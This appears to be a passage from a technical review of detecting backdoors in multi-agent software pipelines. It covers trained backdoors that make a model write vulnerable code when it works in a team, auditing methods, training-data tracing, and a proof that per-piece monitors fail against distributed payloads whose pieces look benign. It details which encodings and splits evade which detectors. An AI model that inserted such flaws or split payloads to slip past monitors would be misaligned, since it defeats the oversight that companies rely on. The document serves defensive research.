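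The classifier also failed on tools that were missing from its training data. Its F1 score was 88.6% when the training and test runs came from the same mix of tools, but zero when it was trained only on the weather, news and geography runs and tested on the database runs. It still ranked most attacks above safe runs, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its alarm threshold was in the wrong place. A version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the text of the runs had an F1 score of 53.1% in the same test. When the training and test tools were swapped, both models scored 64–65%.

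The study's timing results apply to attacks with a final step that the company can block. When the hidden text looked ordinary and the classifier could not use length, a version trained on complete runs typically raised its first alarm at step 12 instead of step 7. By then, most runs contained every piece of the payload, but the outside program had not yet assembled them. A company that uses agents to write software can similarly block an attack between the end of the run and the release of the program, so an alarm at the last step is early enough if the company waits for the detector's result before releasing anything.

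### Workflow scores

*Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System* (Arai, 2026) describes a system that combines several checks for a team with a planner, an executor and a retriever. The first checks compare each agent's reasoning with its action. If the reasoning and action share too few keywords, the system blocks the action. Otherwise, it converts the reasoning steps and the action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the reasoning step most similar to the action. If that similarity is below 0.7, a separate auditor agent decides whether the reasoning supports the action.

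With this order, the auditor could miss the invoice fault. A single similar step is enough for a high score, and the last step of the coder's reasoning describes the code exactly, so the auditor might never examine the earlier false assumption.

The last check concerns the order of events. Arai describes each step by the agent, the type of action and the resource it acts on. The system counts how often one step follows another in harmless runs and uses these counts to estimate probabilities. This is a Markov model, which means that the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. For a workflow W, the anomaly score is

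A(W) = −sum of log P(next step | current step).

Rare transitions have low probabilities and so add a lot to the score. The system raises an alarm if the score is more than three standard deviations above the average for harmless runs.

Suppose that, in the invoice pipeline, the coder follows the designer with probability 0.9, the reviewer follows the coder with probability 0.8, and the tester follows the reviewer with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms, the score is

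A(W) = −(log 0.9 + log 0.8 + log 0.9) ≈ 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.105 ≈ 0.43.

The score is 0.43 whether or not the XML function has its ownership check, because the agents perform the same steps in the same order. If the tester then contacted an outside address, which happens after only 1% of tests, the score would rise by 4.6 and probably trigger an alarm. The model can therefore detect an unusual action during the run, but the content of the code does not affect its score.

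The score also grows with the length of the run. A harmless workflow with 20 transitions, each with a probability of 0.9, scores 2.1, while a workflow with three transitions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, scores 1.8. A company would need to adjust for length, or long projects could cause false alarms and short attacks could go undetected.

Arai's theorem on detecting new attacks assumes that the attack contains at least one transition that never occurred in the harmless runs. The invoice backdoor contains none, so the theorem does not apply to it. The assumption also fits software development poorly. If the model treats every file as a separate resource, writing any new file is an unseen transition, so harmless work would set off the alarm. If it treats all source files as one resource, writing the faulty function looks the same as writing any other code.

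In the experiment, the system blocked all five attacks and allowed all five harmless tasks. With only five attacks, the true detection rate could be much lower than 100%. If it were 48%, the system would still have a 2.5% chance of detecting all five, since 0.48^5 is about 0.025, so 48% is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. By the same calculation, the false positive rate could be as high as 52%.

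The attacks were also easy to recognize. Three requests contained a word such as "SECRET" in double angle brackets, and the other two used phrases such as "executive override". Only one scenario involved coordination between compromised agents. The alert for every attack listed the same five problems, including a suspicious trigger and communication with a suspicious address. None of the alerts mentioned the workflow score, so the experiment provides no evidence that the Markov model contributed to the result. The paper reports an average execution time of 0.00 milliseconds, which is far too short for a call to a language model and suggests that the scenarios were scripted. Arai calls the results preliminary and plans to test the system with real frameworks, including MetaGPT.

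## The view that the model must be tested in matched settings

When a backdoored model writes a vulnerable program, the flaw may look like an ordinary mistake, so a reviewer who finds a missing ownership check in an invoice export has little reason to suspect the model. The reviewer would have more reason if the model included the check in 49 of 50 attempts when working alone, but in only 5 of 50 when its prompt described a team of agents. On this view, the evidence is the difference between the two settings, which a reviewer can't see by examining a single program.

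A company that tests a model only on its own before giving it a role in a pipeline would miss a backdoor that appears only in the pipeline. Testing the model both alone and in the pipeline also gives some warning about programs it has not written yet, which code review cannot do. But the test would find nothing if the model is sound and the fault comes from a malicious request or a bad design.

### A model that reacts to working in a team

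Wang and Mannby built their model organism from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They wrote 63 short Python tasks covering nine common kinds of vulnerability, such as a password written into the code or a disabled certificate check. They used 45 tasks for training and kept 18 for testing. The 2,520 main training examples paired descriptions of a single agent with secure code, and descriptions of a team with working code that contained one vulnerability.

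The tests kept the wording of each task the same and changed only the description of the setting. One task was to write a function that looks up a revision in a version-control system. In the single-agent settings, the model passed the revision's name to the system as plain data, but in the multi-agent settings it inserted the name into a command line, so a user could enter a "name" that runs further commands.

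The model attempted each of the 18 test tasks six times per condition, giving 108 episodes.

| Setting described in the prompt | Human review promised | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Yes | 0% |
| One agent | No | 0% |
| One agent, with multi-agent vocabulary | Yes | 0% |
| Several agents | Yes | 97% |
| Several agents | No | About 100% |

These rates come from checkers written for the specific vulnerabilities. The scanner Bandit flagged about 67% of the multi-agent programs and none of the single-agent ones. It detected six of the nine kinds of vulnerability at medium or high severity, also two thirds, so the 67% is probably lower than the checkers' rate because Bandit's rules have gaps, not because the code is safer.

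The third row shows that words such as "orchestrator" do not trigger the backdoor on their own. In the rows on human review, the model wrote secure code when it worked alone and unsupervised, but vulnerable code in a team whose output a person would review, so an expectation that nobody will check its work cannot explain the misbehavior. The original Qwen model wrote almost no vulnerable code in any condition, so the training must have caused the difference.

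The backdoor also responded to signs of a team that were missing from the training data. Wang and Mannby trained the main model on nine types of sign and held back five, including chatter between agents in a log and requests delivered through a message queue. When tested on the five new types, 97.6% of the main model's programs were vulnerable, compared with 18.5% for a second model trained on only three types. The main model also had more training examples, so the number of examples, their variety, or both could explain the difference. Either way, searching prompts for known trigger phrases would be a poor defence against the main model.

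The result held when the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed, and again with a version of Qwen made for coding. In both cases, all the programs written in response to the new signs were vulnerable, and none of the single-agent programs were. But both models belong to the same family, and the tasks were single functions rather than work in a real project.

### What an AI auditor could tell

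The AI auditor that flagged both the backdoored model and the clean one did much better when it had to name the trigger. In each run, it received 36 unlabelled examples of a model's work from a mix of settings. It identified the multi-agent setting as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none of the 10 runs on the clean model.

Wang and Mannby could score these answers because they had chosen the trigger, but a company would not know the right answer. When the auditor wrongly flagged the clean model, any explanation it gave was false but could look as convincing as the true one. The company should therefore treat the auditor's answer as a hypothesis and test it on new tasks. The backdoored model would again write vulnerable code in the multi-agent setting, whereas a trigger the auditor had imagined should make no difference.

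The ten runs also all involve the same two models, so they show how consistently the auditor judged this pair but are weak evidence of how it would do on others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing agent on 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. Its guesses included a correct one in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete.

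Most of the improvement was on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, as Wang and Mannby's were. The agent also had a harder task than Wang and Mannby's auditor, because it had to find revealing situations itself, while the auditor received examples from both sides of the trigger. A success rate of nine in ten is therefore too optimistic for a company that does not know which settings to compare.

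### Running a matched test

Wang and Mannby call their approach differential auditing and present it as a proof of concept. A company could turn it into a procedure like this:

1. Choose tasks with a security requirement that a program or a person can check, such as "users may export only their own invoices".
2. Write two or more settings for each task. Keep the task's wording identical and change one thing at a time. Include a control that uses the vocabulary of the suspected trigger without the situation itself.
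3. Run every task several times in every setting, with the same model version and the same options.
4. Check all the programs in the same way, without telling the checker which setting each one came from.
5. Compare the settings task by task.
6. Repeat any striking comparison with new tasks and with a reference model that the company has reason to trust.

For step 5, the company can calculate

average difference = (1/n) × sum over the n tasks of (share vulnerable in setting A − share vulnerable in setting B).

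For example, the model attempts three tasks six times each in both settings. In the team setting, 5, 6 and 3 of the programs are vulnerable, compared with 1, 4 and 1 in the single-agent setting. The differences are 4/6, 2/6 and 2/6, which average about 44 percentage points. Most of the programs for the second task are vulnerable in both settings, so the task is probably difficult, and comparing each task across the two settings keeps that difficulty from distorting the result.

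In the invoice case, the company could ask the coder for the XML export with the original specification alone, and then with the designer's document added. If the ownership check disappears only when the document is present, the document may be the cause. If the reference model also leaves out the check when given the document, the coder's model is probably sound and is following a bad design.

### Triggers that only sometimes work

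Wang and Mannby's backdoor is easy to measure because it works almost every time. Five programs per setting would be enough to show a jump from 0% to 100%. A trigger that only makes flaws more common is much harder to find.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides an example from a released model, DeepSeek-R1. According to The Hacker News (2025), the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the model as a coding agent for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

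A company would need about 410 independent programs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. With the 108 that Wang and Mannby used, the chance would be about 30%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike's larger test used 30,250 prompts, with 50 tasks in 121 configurations, each run five times.

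Testing so many settings can also produce false positives. If a company compares 120 settings with a baseline at the 5% level, it should expect about six apparent triggers even in a clean model. The last step of the procedure therefore repeats the comparison with new tasks.

A confirmed difference does not prove that anyone planted it. In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief UK, CrowdStrike describes its results in terms of biases in the model's weights, and stresses that the trigger words make the code less secure on average, not every time. An attacker could want such a weak effect, because each flaw would be easy to dismiss. A company can still decide that a model is unsuitable for a particular job without knowing what caused the difference.

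CrowdStrike also recommends testing an agent in the environment where it will work, because general benchmarks are not enough. Wang and Mannby have not done this. Their prompts only describe other agents, and nobody has tested whether the backdoor would respond to real messages from other agents or to files that change while the model works. The condition that triggers a backdoor may also lie outside the prompt. *FloatDoor* (2026) demonstrates a model that writes more vulnerable code on one hardware platform than on another from identical prompts, so an auditor who used only the second platform could miss the backdoor.

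### Matching programs instead of settings

*The Double Life of Code World Models* (Sahoo, 2025) applies a similar idea to programs. Its Cross-Trace Verification Protocol creates several variants of a program that should do the same thing, for example by renaming variables, changing the layout or adding code that has no effect. It then asks an untrusted model to predict each variant's trace without running the code. A trace lists the values of the variables at each step and the final output. The idea is that a backdoor tied to one form of the code will make the traces disagree.

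For each pair of traces, the protocol calculates

similarity = α × length agreement + β × state agreement + γ × output agreement,

where the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and two traces have eight and ten steps. The length agreement is 8/10. If the variables match in six of the first eight steps, the state agreement is 6/8, and if the outputs are the same, the output agreement is 1. The similarity is then 0.85.

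A program's consistency score is a high percentile of all these similarities, such as the 80th. The protocol rejects programs that score below a lower threshold and accepts those that score above an upper one. For scores in between, a trusted model also predicts a trace, and the protocol checks whether that trace agrees with the others.

Sahoo tested this on 60 malicious and 40 harmless programs:

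| Variants requested per program | Malicious programs flagged | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 of 60 | 40 of 40 |
| 5 | 50 of 60 | 39 of 40 |
| 10 | 50 of 60 | 39 of 40 |
| 20 | 52 of 60 | 40 of 40 |

Averaged over the four rows, the protocol flagged 83.8% of malicious programs and 98.8% of harmless ones, which is worse than chance. With ten variants, it judged 51 of the 100 programs correctly, while flagging every program would have been correct for 60. A simple search for suspicious patterns caught 31 malicious programs and raised no false alarms. Some of those programs may have been easy to spot, since the patterns included the word "BACKDOOR".

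Several features of the method could explain the false alarms. Language models make mistakes when they predict how code will run, and the protocol treats these mistakes as signs of a backdoor. The state comparison requires identical variable assignments, so renaming a variable could lower the score of a correct prediction unless the system translates the names back. The protocol also rejects any program for which it has fewer than two usable traces. When it requested three variants, it averaged only 1.6 traces per program, so it may have rejected many programs for this reason alone.

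Better predictions would not solve the problem in the invoice case. The XML function returns another customer's invoice no matter what its variables are called. A model that predicted every variant perfectly would therefore produce consistent traces, and the protocol would accept the function.

The same problem undermines the paper's theoretical argument that backdoors become exponentially harder to hide as the number of variants grows. Sahoo estimates the probability that a backdoor looks consistent across k variants as

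P(consistent) = (N/M)^(k−1),

where N is the number of possible programs and M the much larger number of possible traces. This treats the traces as independent. But the variants are supposed to behave identically, so their correct traces are anything but independent, and the probability for the XML function would be close to 1. The abstract also reports exponential growth in the cost of verification, but the measured cost grows linearly, from 4 times that of a single prediction with three variants to 21 times with twenty.

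Sahoo acknowledges that the theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions that fail in practice and calls the false positive rates unacceptably high. The paper describes no test on a model known to have a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether inconsistent predictions would reveal one.

### Tracing a bad completion to its training data

Once somebody has found a harmful output, the model's maker may want to know which training examples caused it. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, present CodeTracer, which needs only the training data used to adapt the model, the user's prompt and the bad code. It works in three stages:

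1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a "fingerprint" of the bad code. This describes the unsafe behaviour and other ways of writing it, and leaves out details such as variable names.
2. A second model converts the bad code and every function in the training data into lists of numbers. CodeTracer selects the 500 training files that contain the most similar functions.
3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour.

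In the second stage, a file's score is that of its most similar function:

H(c, d) = max over i of sim(f(c), f(dᵢ)),

where c is the bad code, dᵢ is the i-th function in file d, f converts code into numbers and sim measures similarity. Taking the maximum means that an attacker cannot hide one bad function by surrounding it with many harmless ones.

Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files (140 for the TrojanPuzzle attack) among 80,000 clean Python files. They tested eight attacks with three vulnerabilities: unsafe web templates, disabled certificate checks and network services open to every connection. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell from 17–89% to at most 3%. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

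CodeTracer also wrongly flagged 25–72 clean files per test. The paper rounds this to a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct for 80,000 files but makes CodeTracer look more precise than it was. In every attack with 20 poisoned files, most of the flagged files were clean. Even if CodeTracer found all 20, only 44% of its flags would be correct with 25 false positives, and only 22% with 72. The language model in the third stage receives just 500 files, so it wrongly flagged about 5–15% of the clean files it examined. Losing 72 of 80,000 files would hardly matter for training, but an investigator trying to find out who planted the poisoned files would have many false leads.

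Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that the three vulnerabilities are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar examples. It also notes that GPT-4.1 both writes the fingerprint and judges the candidates, but Gao and colleagues repeated one part of the test with five other language models, and the miss rate stayed at or below 4%.

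Attempts to evade CodeTracer had little effect. It missed 5% of the poisoned files when the attacker padded the bad functions with irrelevant code, 2% when the attacker added misleading comments telling the language model to ignore the code, and 2% when the attacker spread the unsafe behaviour over several functions that were harmless on their own. The last attack resembles a distributed backdoor, but here CodeTracer started from a completion already known to be bad.

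CodeTracer's main limitation for semantic backdoors is that someone must first notice the missing ownership check and suspect the model. An attacker could also submit a false report to make the model's maker remove good training data, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person review reports. A company that uses another firm's model usually can't access the training data, and a backdoor in a chat template or in directly edited weights would leave no poisoned training file to find.

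Tracing one bad completion may also leave other backdoors in place. In one experiment, the training data contained four kinds of poisoned examples, and CodeTracer correctly picked out only the kind behind the reported completion. Wang and Mannby's model learned nine kinds of vulnerability, so tracing a disabled certificate check might find the examples that taught that flaw and miss those that taught the other eight. The fingerprint also describes the unsafe code, not the condition that triggers it, so an investigator would still have to compare the prompts in the flagged examples or run a matched test to find out that the model reacts to working in a team.

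## Can a detector that sees only one piece be enough?

Running one check on each file or message costs a company less than collecting the specification, the code, the agents' conversations and the system events and examining them together. Whether that check is enough depends on how different an attack looks from legitimate work in the evidence the check receives. In July 2026, two researchers published a proof that there is a limit to what any such check can catch, along with tests on distributed backdoors.

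The proof covers every possible detector, but it rules out detection only where attacks and harmless work look alike. Experiments are needed to find out whether attackers can make them look alike, and whether they usually do.

### The distance between benign and attack pieces

To measure local benignness, or how harmless the pieces of an attack look in a detector's view, imagine collecting all the pieces that the detector would receive in benign runs, and all those it would receive in attack runs. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two collections in the share of pieces that have some property:

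TV = max over all sets A of observations |P_attack(A) − P_benign(A)|.

A distance of 0 means the two collections contain the same mix of observations, and a distance of 1 means they share no observations. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) uses the same measure for backdoors in trained models.

Suppose that a detector receives only the length of each message:

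| Length | Benign messages | Attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 45% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Long | 20% | 25% |

The largest difference is 5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.05. If the attacker changed the lengths to make both columns the same, the distance would be 0 and the messages would be indistinguishable from benign ones in this view. They might still be easy to recognize in a view that included their text.

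"Looks harmless" therefore has a statistical meaning here. A message that seems odd to a reader is not evidence of an attack if equally odd messages are just as common in harmless runs as in attacked ones.

### Why no detector can beat the distance

For any detector that judges one piece at a time,

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

To prove this, let φ(o) be the probability that the detector flags observation o. It is usually 0 or 1, but a detector may also decide at random. The true positive rate is the sum of φ(o) × P_attack(o) over all observations, and the false positive rate is the sum of φ(o) × P_benign(o). The difference between them is

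sum over o of φ(o) × [P_attack(o) − P_benign(o)].

1. Drop every observation that is at least as common in benign runs as in attacks. Those terms are negative or zero, so the sum cannot get smaller.
2. Replace φ(o) with 1 in the remaining terms. These terms are positive and φ(o) is never more than 1, so again the sum cannot get smaller.
3. The result is the difference between the two collections for the set of all observations that are more common in attacks. No other set has a larger difference, so this is the total variation distance.

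With a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 5%, a detector can therefore catch at most 10% of attacks. It reaches 10% if, for example, one kind of message makes up 10% of attack messages and 5% of benign ones, and the detector flags exactly that kind. In the example with message lengths, the best detector with a 5% false positive rate flags a quarter of the long messages at random, which catches only 6.25% of the attack messages.

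The proof does not depend on the detector's size, training or computing power. If the distance is small, replacing a simple classifier with the best available language model will not help, but giving the detector different evidence might.

The distance also limits AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½ × TV².

At a distance of 0.05, no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.549. A high AUROC proves that the pieces are distinguishable, because the distance is at least the AUROC minus ½, but an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that they are indistinguishable. If half of all attack messages were shorter than every benign message and the other half were longer, a detector that ranked messages by length would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but one that flagged both unusually short and unusually long messages would be perfect.

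### Two random strings

A detector that sees either piece alone may be unable to tell an attack from a benign run, even if one that sees both almost always can. For example, suppose two agents each send a ten-bit string, which has 1,024 possible values. In benign runs, the agents choose their strings independently and at random. In attacks, the first string is also random, but the second is a copy of it.

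A detector that receives only one string gets a random value in both cases. Every value has a probability of 1/1,024, so the distance is 0 and the true positive rate must equal the false positive rate. A detector that receives both strings can catch every attack by raising an alarm whenever they are equal. The strings in a benign run match by chance once in 1,024 runs, so its false positive rate is about 0.1%.

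The distance between the individual strings is 0, but the distance between the pairs is 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. The theorem therefore rules out catching a distributed backdoor only in a view where the pieces look benign.

### Several alarms in one run

A company might hope to get around the limit by checking every piece separately and stopping the run if any of them raises an alarm. The two researchers also worked out a limit for this arrangement. If piece i has a false positive rate of αᵢ and a distance of TVᵢ, then for the whole run

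false positive rate ≤ sum of αᵢ

true positive rate ≤ sum of αᵢ + sum of TVᵢ.

With three pieces, each with a 5% false positive rate and a distance of 0.05, the company can catch at most 30% of attacks. If the false alarms are independent, it also stops 14.3% of harmless runs. Much of the apparent improvement comes from accepting more false alarms.

However, small differences can add up. Suppose an attack has ten pieces, each at a distance of 0.05, and the company sets its thresholds so that it stops only 5% of harmless runs. The true positive rate can then be at most about 55%. The actual rate may be lower, but an attacker who uses more pieces must make each one harder to distinguish from ordinary work to be sure of staying hidden.

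In the two-string example, separate alarms can stop a larger share of benign runs than of attacks. If a detector flags the same 5% of values in both places, it stops 9.75% of benign runs, because either string may be flagged. It stops only 5% of attacks, because the two strings are equal, so either both are flagged or neither is. These limits do not apply to a detector that examines the pieces together, such as the test for equality.

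### Tests with pieces that look ordinary

The researchers tested these ideas on recorded and live runs of Collaborative Shadows, the distributed attack that Fernandez Arias and colleagues later rebuilt. They gradually made the pieces look more like normal text and compared a detector that examines one piece at a time with one that examines them all together. The table shows the average AUROC over five repetitions.

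| Appearance of the pieces | One piece at a time | All pieces together |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded text, in five versions | 0.86–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half ordinary words | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 80% ordinary words | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary sentences | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Control with nothing to assemble | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The first column supports the researchers' argument, because splitting the payload was not enough to hide it. The detector lost most of its signal only when the pieces looked ordinary. Even the ordinary-looking sentences may not have been perfectly benign, because an AUROC of 0.60 implies a distance of at least 0.10 if the excess over 0.5 is real. The score varied by about 0.07 between repetitions. Taint tracking was perfect on the two simplest encoded versions and at chance on everything else.

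The perfect scores in the second column overstate how well that detector works. It knew the marker that linked the pieces of an attack, and its score fell to chance when the marker changed. It also scored 0.86 on the control, which the researchers think may reflect a remaining difference in length.

A test on AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt injection attacks, is stronger evidence because it used a detector that came with the collection. The detector's AUROC was 0.82–0.84 when the pieces carried suspicious text, but fell to chance when each piece looked harmless on its own. It gave those pieces an average score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for harmless messages, and caught none of them even when allowed a false alarm rate of up to 10%.

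The researchers then ran the whole attack with four open models. Checking the pieces one at a time blocked every attack with conspicuous pieces, including a version written in ordinary words that still left detectable patterns. The same check blocked no attacks when the pieces were locally benign, and the attack succeeded in 58–100% of runs, depending on the model. The payload had the same purpose throughout, so a good explanation for the difference is the change in what the detector could observe.

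A detector can do well on a test set by measuring length, without having learned anything about attacks, so the researchers also had to rule this out. On R-Judge, a public test of whether models can recognize risky agent behaviour, a classifier that knew only the length of each record had an AUROC of 0.940, about 96% of the score of a detector that could use the full content. When the researchers matched the length of an attack to that of harmless records, a detector that relied on length fell to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

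### Recovering the structure of the code

A company usually has many records of harmless runs and few or no examples of attacks, so the researchers trained a detector only on harmless runs. It joined the pieces of each run and looked for signs that the result was structured like a program, such as import statements, brackets and lines that a Python interpreter could parse. Its average AUROC was 0.874 across four versions of the attack, one of which had no marker linking the pieces.

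This is a good result for a detector that never saw an attack in training, but the detector is still far from usable as an alarm. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 25% of attacks, and at 1% it caught 6%. Most of its ability came from one feature, the density of code-like text. Without that feature, the AUROC fell to 0.465.

The test also doesn't prove that the detector needed to join the pieces, because each piece contained a readable part of the program, and a simple check for code in individual pieces perfectly separated attacks from benign runs. The detector that did no better than chance on single pieces used general text statistics and didn't look for code. In the theorem's terms, the distance between the pieces was large, but this detector didn't use it.

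The four versions also carried the same payload and differed only in the marker around each piece. The 0.874 is therefore evidence that the method works with unfamiliar markers, but not that it works with unfamiliar payloads. When the researchers replaced the program with a harmful instruction in plain English and removed formatting clues, the AUROC fell to 0.406.

### Seeing every piece is not always enough

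Giving a detector all the pieces will not help if it can't recognize what they form together. The researchers tested several detectors on the same 50 locally benign attacks, with thresholds meant to allow a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Receives all pieces | Knows the encoding | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on single pieces | No | No | 0 of 50 |
| Search for code across all pieces | Yes | No | 0 of 50 |
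| Set of common decoders | Yes | No | 0 of 50 |
| Search by a language model | Yes | No | 6 of 50 |
| Trained detector on the whole run | Yes | No | 10 of 50 |
| Gate that decodes the pieces first | Yes | Yes | 50 of 50 |

Flagging 5% of runs at random would block two or three attacks, so blocking six is only a small improvement. In that test, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read all the pieces and made up to five guesses at what they contained. A program then checked whether any guess looked like harmful code. The model sometimes produced code-like guesses for harmless runs too, and one of these scored higher than any guess for an attack.

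The model's first impression was more useful than its reconstructions. It called 76% of the attacks suspicious, compared with 34% of the harmless runs. By the theorem, this gap of 42 percentage points implies a distance of about 0.42 in the model's view, with some error because there were only 50 runs of each kind. Its judgments reflected a real difference between attacks and harmless runs, but a company could hardly act on them, because it would have to stop a third of its harmless runs.

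The gate succeeded because the researchers told it how the attacker had encoded the payload. A defender won't normally have this information, so the researchers describe the gate as a diagnostic upper limit, not a defence that a company could use. The result does show that the missing evidence was present in the pieces, because the gate received no other material from the run.

The theorem therefore does not explain the failures of the other broad detectors. Suppose that in the two-string example, the attacker looks up the second string in a fixed secret table instead of copying the first. The pairs are still very different from benign pairs, so the distance remains 0.999. A detector with the table can catch every attack, but one that only tests for equality will catch almost none, even though it receives the same strings. The theorem identifies when detection is impossible, whereas this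 detector has enough evidence and fails because it uses the wrong test.

The researchers found the same pattern with a second published encoding. Detectors that could not decode the pieces blocked none of 50 attacks, and the gate blocked all 50. The trained detector that had caught ten attacks in the earlier test caught none here, which suggests it had reacted to the appearance of the first encoding. Results from two encodings do not establish how the detectors would do on others.

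### When harmless runs also contain code

In most of these tests, the benign runs contained no code. That made the task easier, because anything that looked like a program was suspicious. In a pipeline that writes software, nearly every benign run contains a program.

When the researchers added ordinary code to the benign runs, the detector that looked for code structure without decoding the pieces had an AUROC of 0.090. This means a benign run scored higher than an attack in about 91% of pairs, because real code looks more like code than a program hidden in ordinary sentences does.

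Reversing the detector's scores would turn 0.090 into 0.910, but the reversed detector would treat the absence of code as a sign of an attack and flag plain harmless messages.

The gate still separated the two groups perfectly after decoding, although its threshold would have needed adjusting. Harmless runs without code had scored at most 0.120, while harmless runs with code scored 0.897 on average and attacks scored 1.240. A company that set its threshold just above 0.120 would have blocked much ordinary programming work.

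These experiments also cover only a narrow range of attacks. The main tests used payloads split into three pieces, all from one family of programs that send data to an outside address. In a smaller test with different numbers of pieces, a detector that checked each piece individually caught none of the attacks with two, three or five pieces, but 90% of those with ten. None of the tests used a semantic backdoor like the invoice export, which has no encoded program or suspicious code to reconstruct.

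### The same code under two specifications

The theorem applies to the invoice example, and the argument doesn't depend on the encoding. Two companies could run exactly the same invoicing program, including the XML export that has no ownership check. At the first company, hundreds of customers have accounts, and the specification lets users export only their own invoices. At the second, the program is an internal tool whose only account belongs to the administrator, and the specification lets the administrator export every invoice.

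The XML function is a fault in the first company and correct in the second. A detector that receives only the code gets the same input in both cases, so it must flag both programs or neither. If it decides at random, it must flag each with the same probability. The distance between the two cases is 0, so a detector cannot distinguish them using the code without its specification.

Running the program does not solve this problem. Given the same user and invoice, both copies return the same file, and only the specification determines whether they should have returned it. Reading the agents' messages may not help either. If both designers wrote that XML exports need no ownership check, the messages also match, and the detector still needs the original requirement.

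*AGATE* (2026) makes a similar point about attacks made up of several agent actions. Reading a file, changing a setting and forwarding a message can each be legitimate. Whether the combination is harmful depends on the order of the actions, their details and what the user authorized. In the invoice case, the specification defines what is authorized.

This argument proves that code alone cannot separate these two programs, but it does not show that code is usually uninformative. Suppose that every faulty export in a large collection lacks an ownership check, and so do 10% of the correct ones, because they are in administrators' tools or the program checks ownership somewhere the detector cannot see. A detector that flags every export without a check then catches all the faults with a false positive rate of 10%. The distance between faulty and correct exports in its view is 0.9, so the detector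 is well worth using.

If one export in 1,000 is faulty, the detector raises about 100 false alarms for each real fault. A reviewer can tell them apart using the specification and the rest of the program, but not from the code the detector received, because all the flagged exports lack the check. A code-only detector can therefore be a useful first stage for this kind of backdoor, but it isn't enough on its own.

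Even with the specification, the first company can't tell a mistake from a deliberate omission. It can fix the fault without knowing which it was, but it needs other evidence to decide whether to keep using the agent that designed the program.

### Real attacks often leave local traces

Local benignness protects only the attackers who achieve it, and many do not. Fernandez Arias and colleagues, who include both researchers behind the proof, could usually detect encrypted text from a single step but had less success with ordinary words. They describe this as noticing that someone is planting a payload, which is easier than working out what the payload is. Noticing may be enough for a company that only has to stop the run.

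In one experiment by Fernandez Arias and colleagues, looking at more of the run may have made detection harder. They trained three outlier detectors on clean runs and gave them statistics averaged over each entire run. None had an AUROC above 0.7, and none did better than chance when the test used different tools from training. They say that averaging diluted a signal that was present in only one or two steps.

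*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares narrow and broad views on a different problem. In its first test, a user splits a harmful request into three to thirteen smaller requests that look innocent. A monitor that received only the agent's current message had an AUROC of 0.904, and one that received the whole conversation had 0.960. With at most 10% false alarms, the first monitor caught 78% of the attacks and the second caught 96%.

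The order changed on prompt injection attacks. The monitor given only the current message scored 0.921, while the one given the whole conversation and told to judge the intent behind the tasks scored 0.521, close to chance. When Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the same conversation but asked it to judge the agent's current action, the score rose to 0.985, higher than with the current message alone.

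These results are good evidence that a single message can reveal a distributed attack, at least when the agent itself must eventually do something harmful, such as send stolen passwords. The invoice pipeline never reaches such a step. The Gemma 4 model also wrote all the agents' messages in the study and simulated the tools, so real runs may leave fewer or different clues.

Malicious packages in public software collections provide evidence from real attackers. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,420 malicious versions of packages from npm, the main public source of JavaScript packages, and found no attempt to evade detection in 80.3% of them. GuardDog, a tool that checks code and package descriptions against fixed rules, caught 89.9% of the malicious versions and wrongly flagged about 2.5% of 7,288 popular harmless packages.

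Those figures may slightly overstate GuardDog's performance, because the researchers used GuardDog and a second tool to find the places human experts should examine when checking which packages were really malicious. Still, a detector with a narrow view can catch a large share of real malware. Most of these attackers ran commands or collected and sent out data, and they had little reason to hide this well because npm did not scan packages before publishing them.

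Malicious packages can also become harder to distinguish from harmless ones without any clever disguise. One of the machine-learning detectors that Guo and colleagues tested caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. By then, malware had become shorter and simpler, and its statistics resembled those of harmless packages. GuardDog did better on later packages because its rules covered the installation commands that attackers were using.

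*An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 16,272 malicious packages. Of the 6,443 with a recorded method of evasion, 6,360 encoded or otherwise obscured their code. At most 83 relied only on another method, such as dividing the payload.

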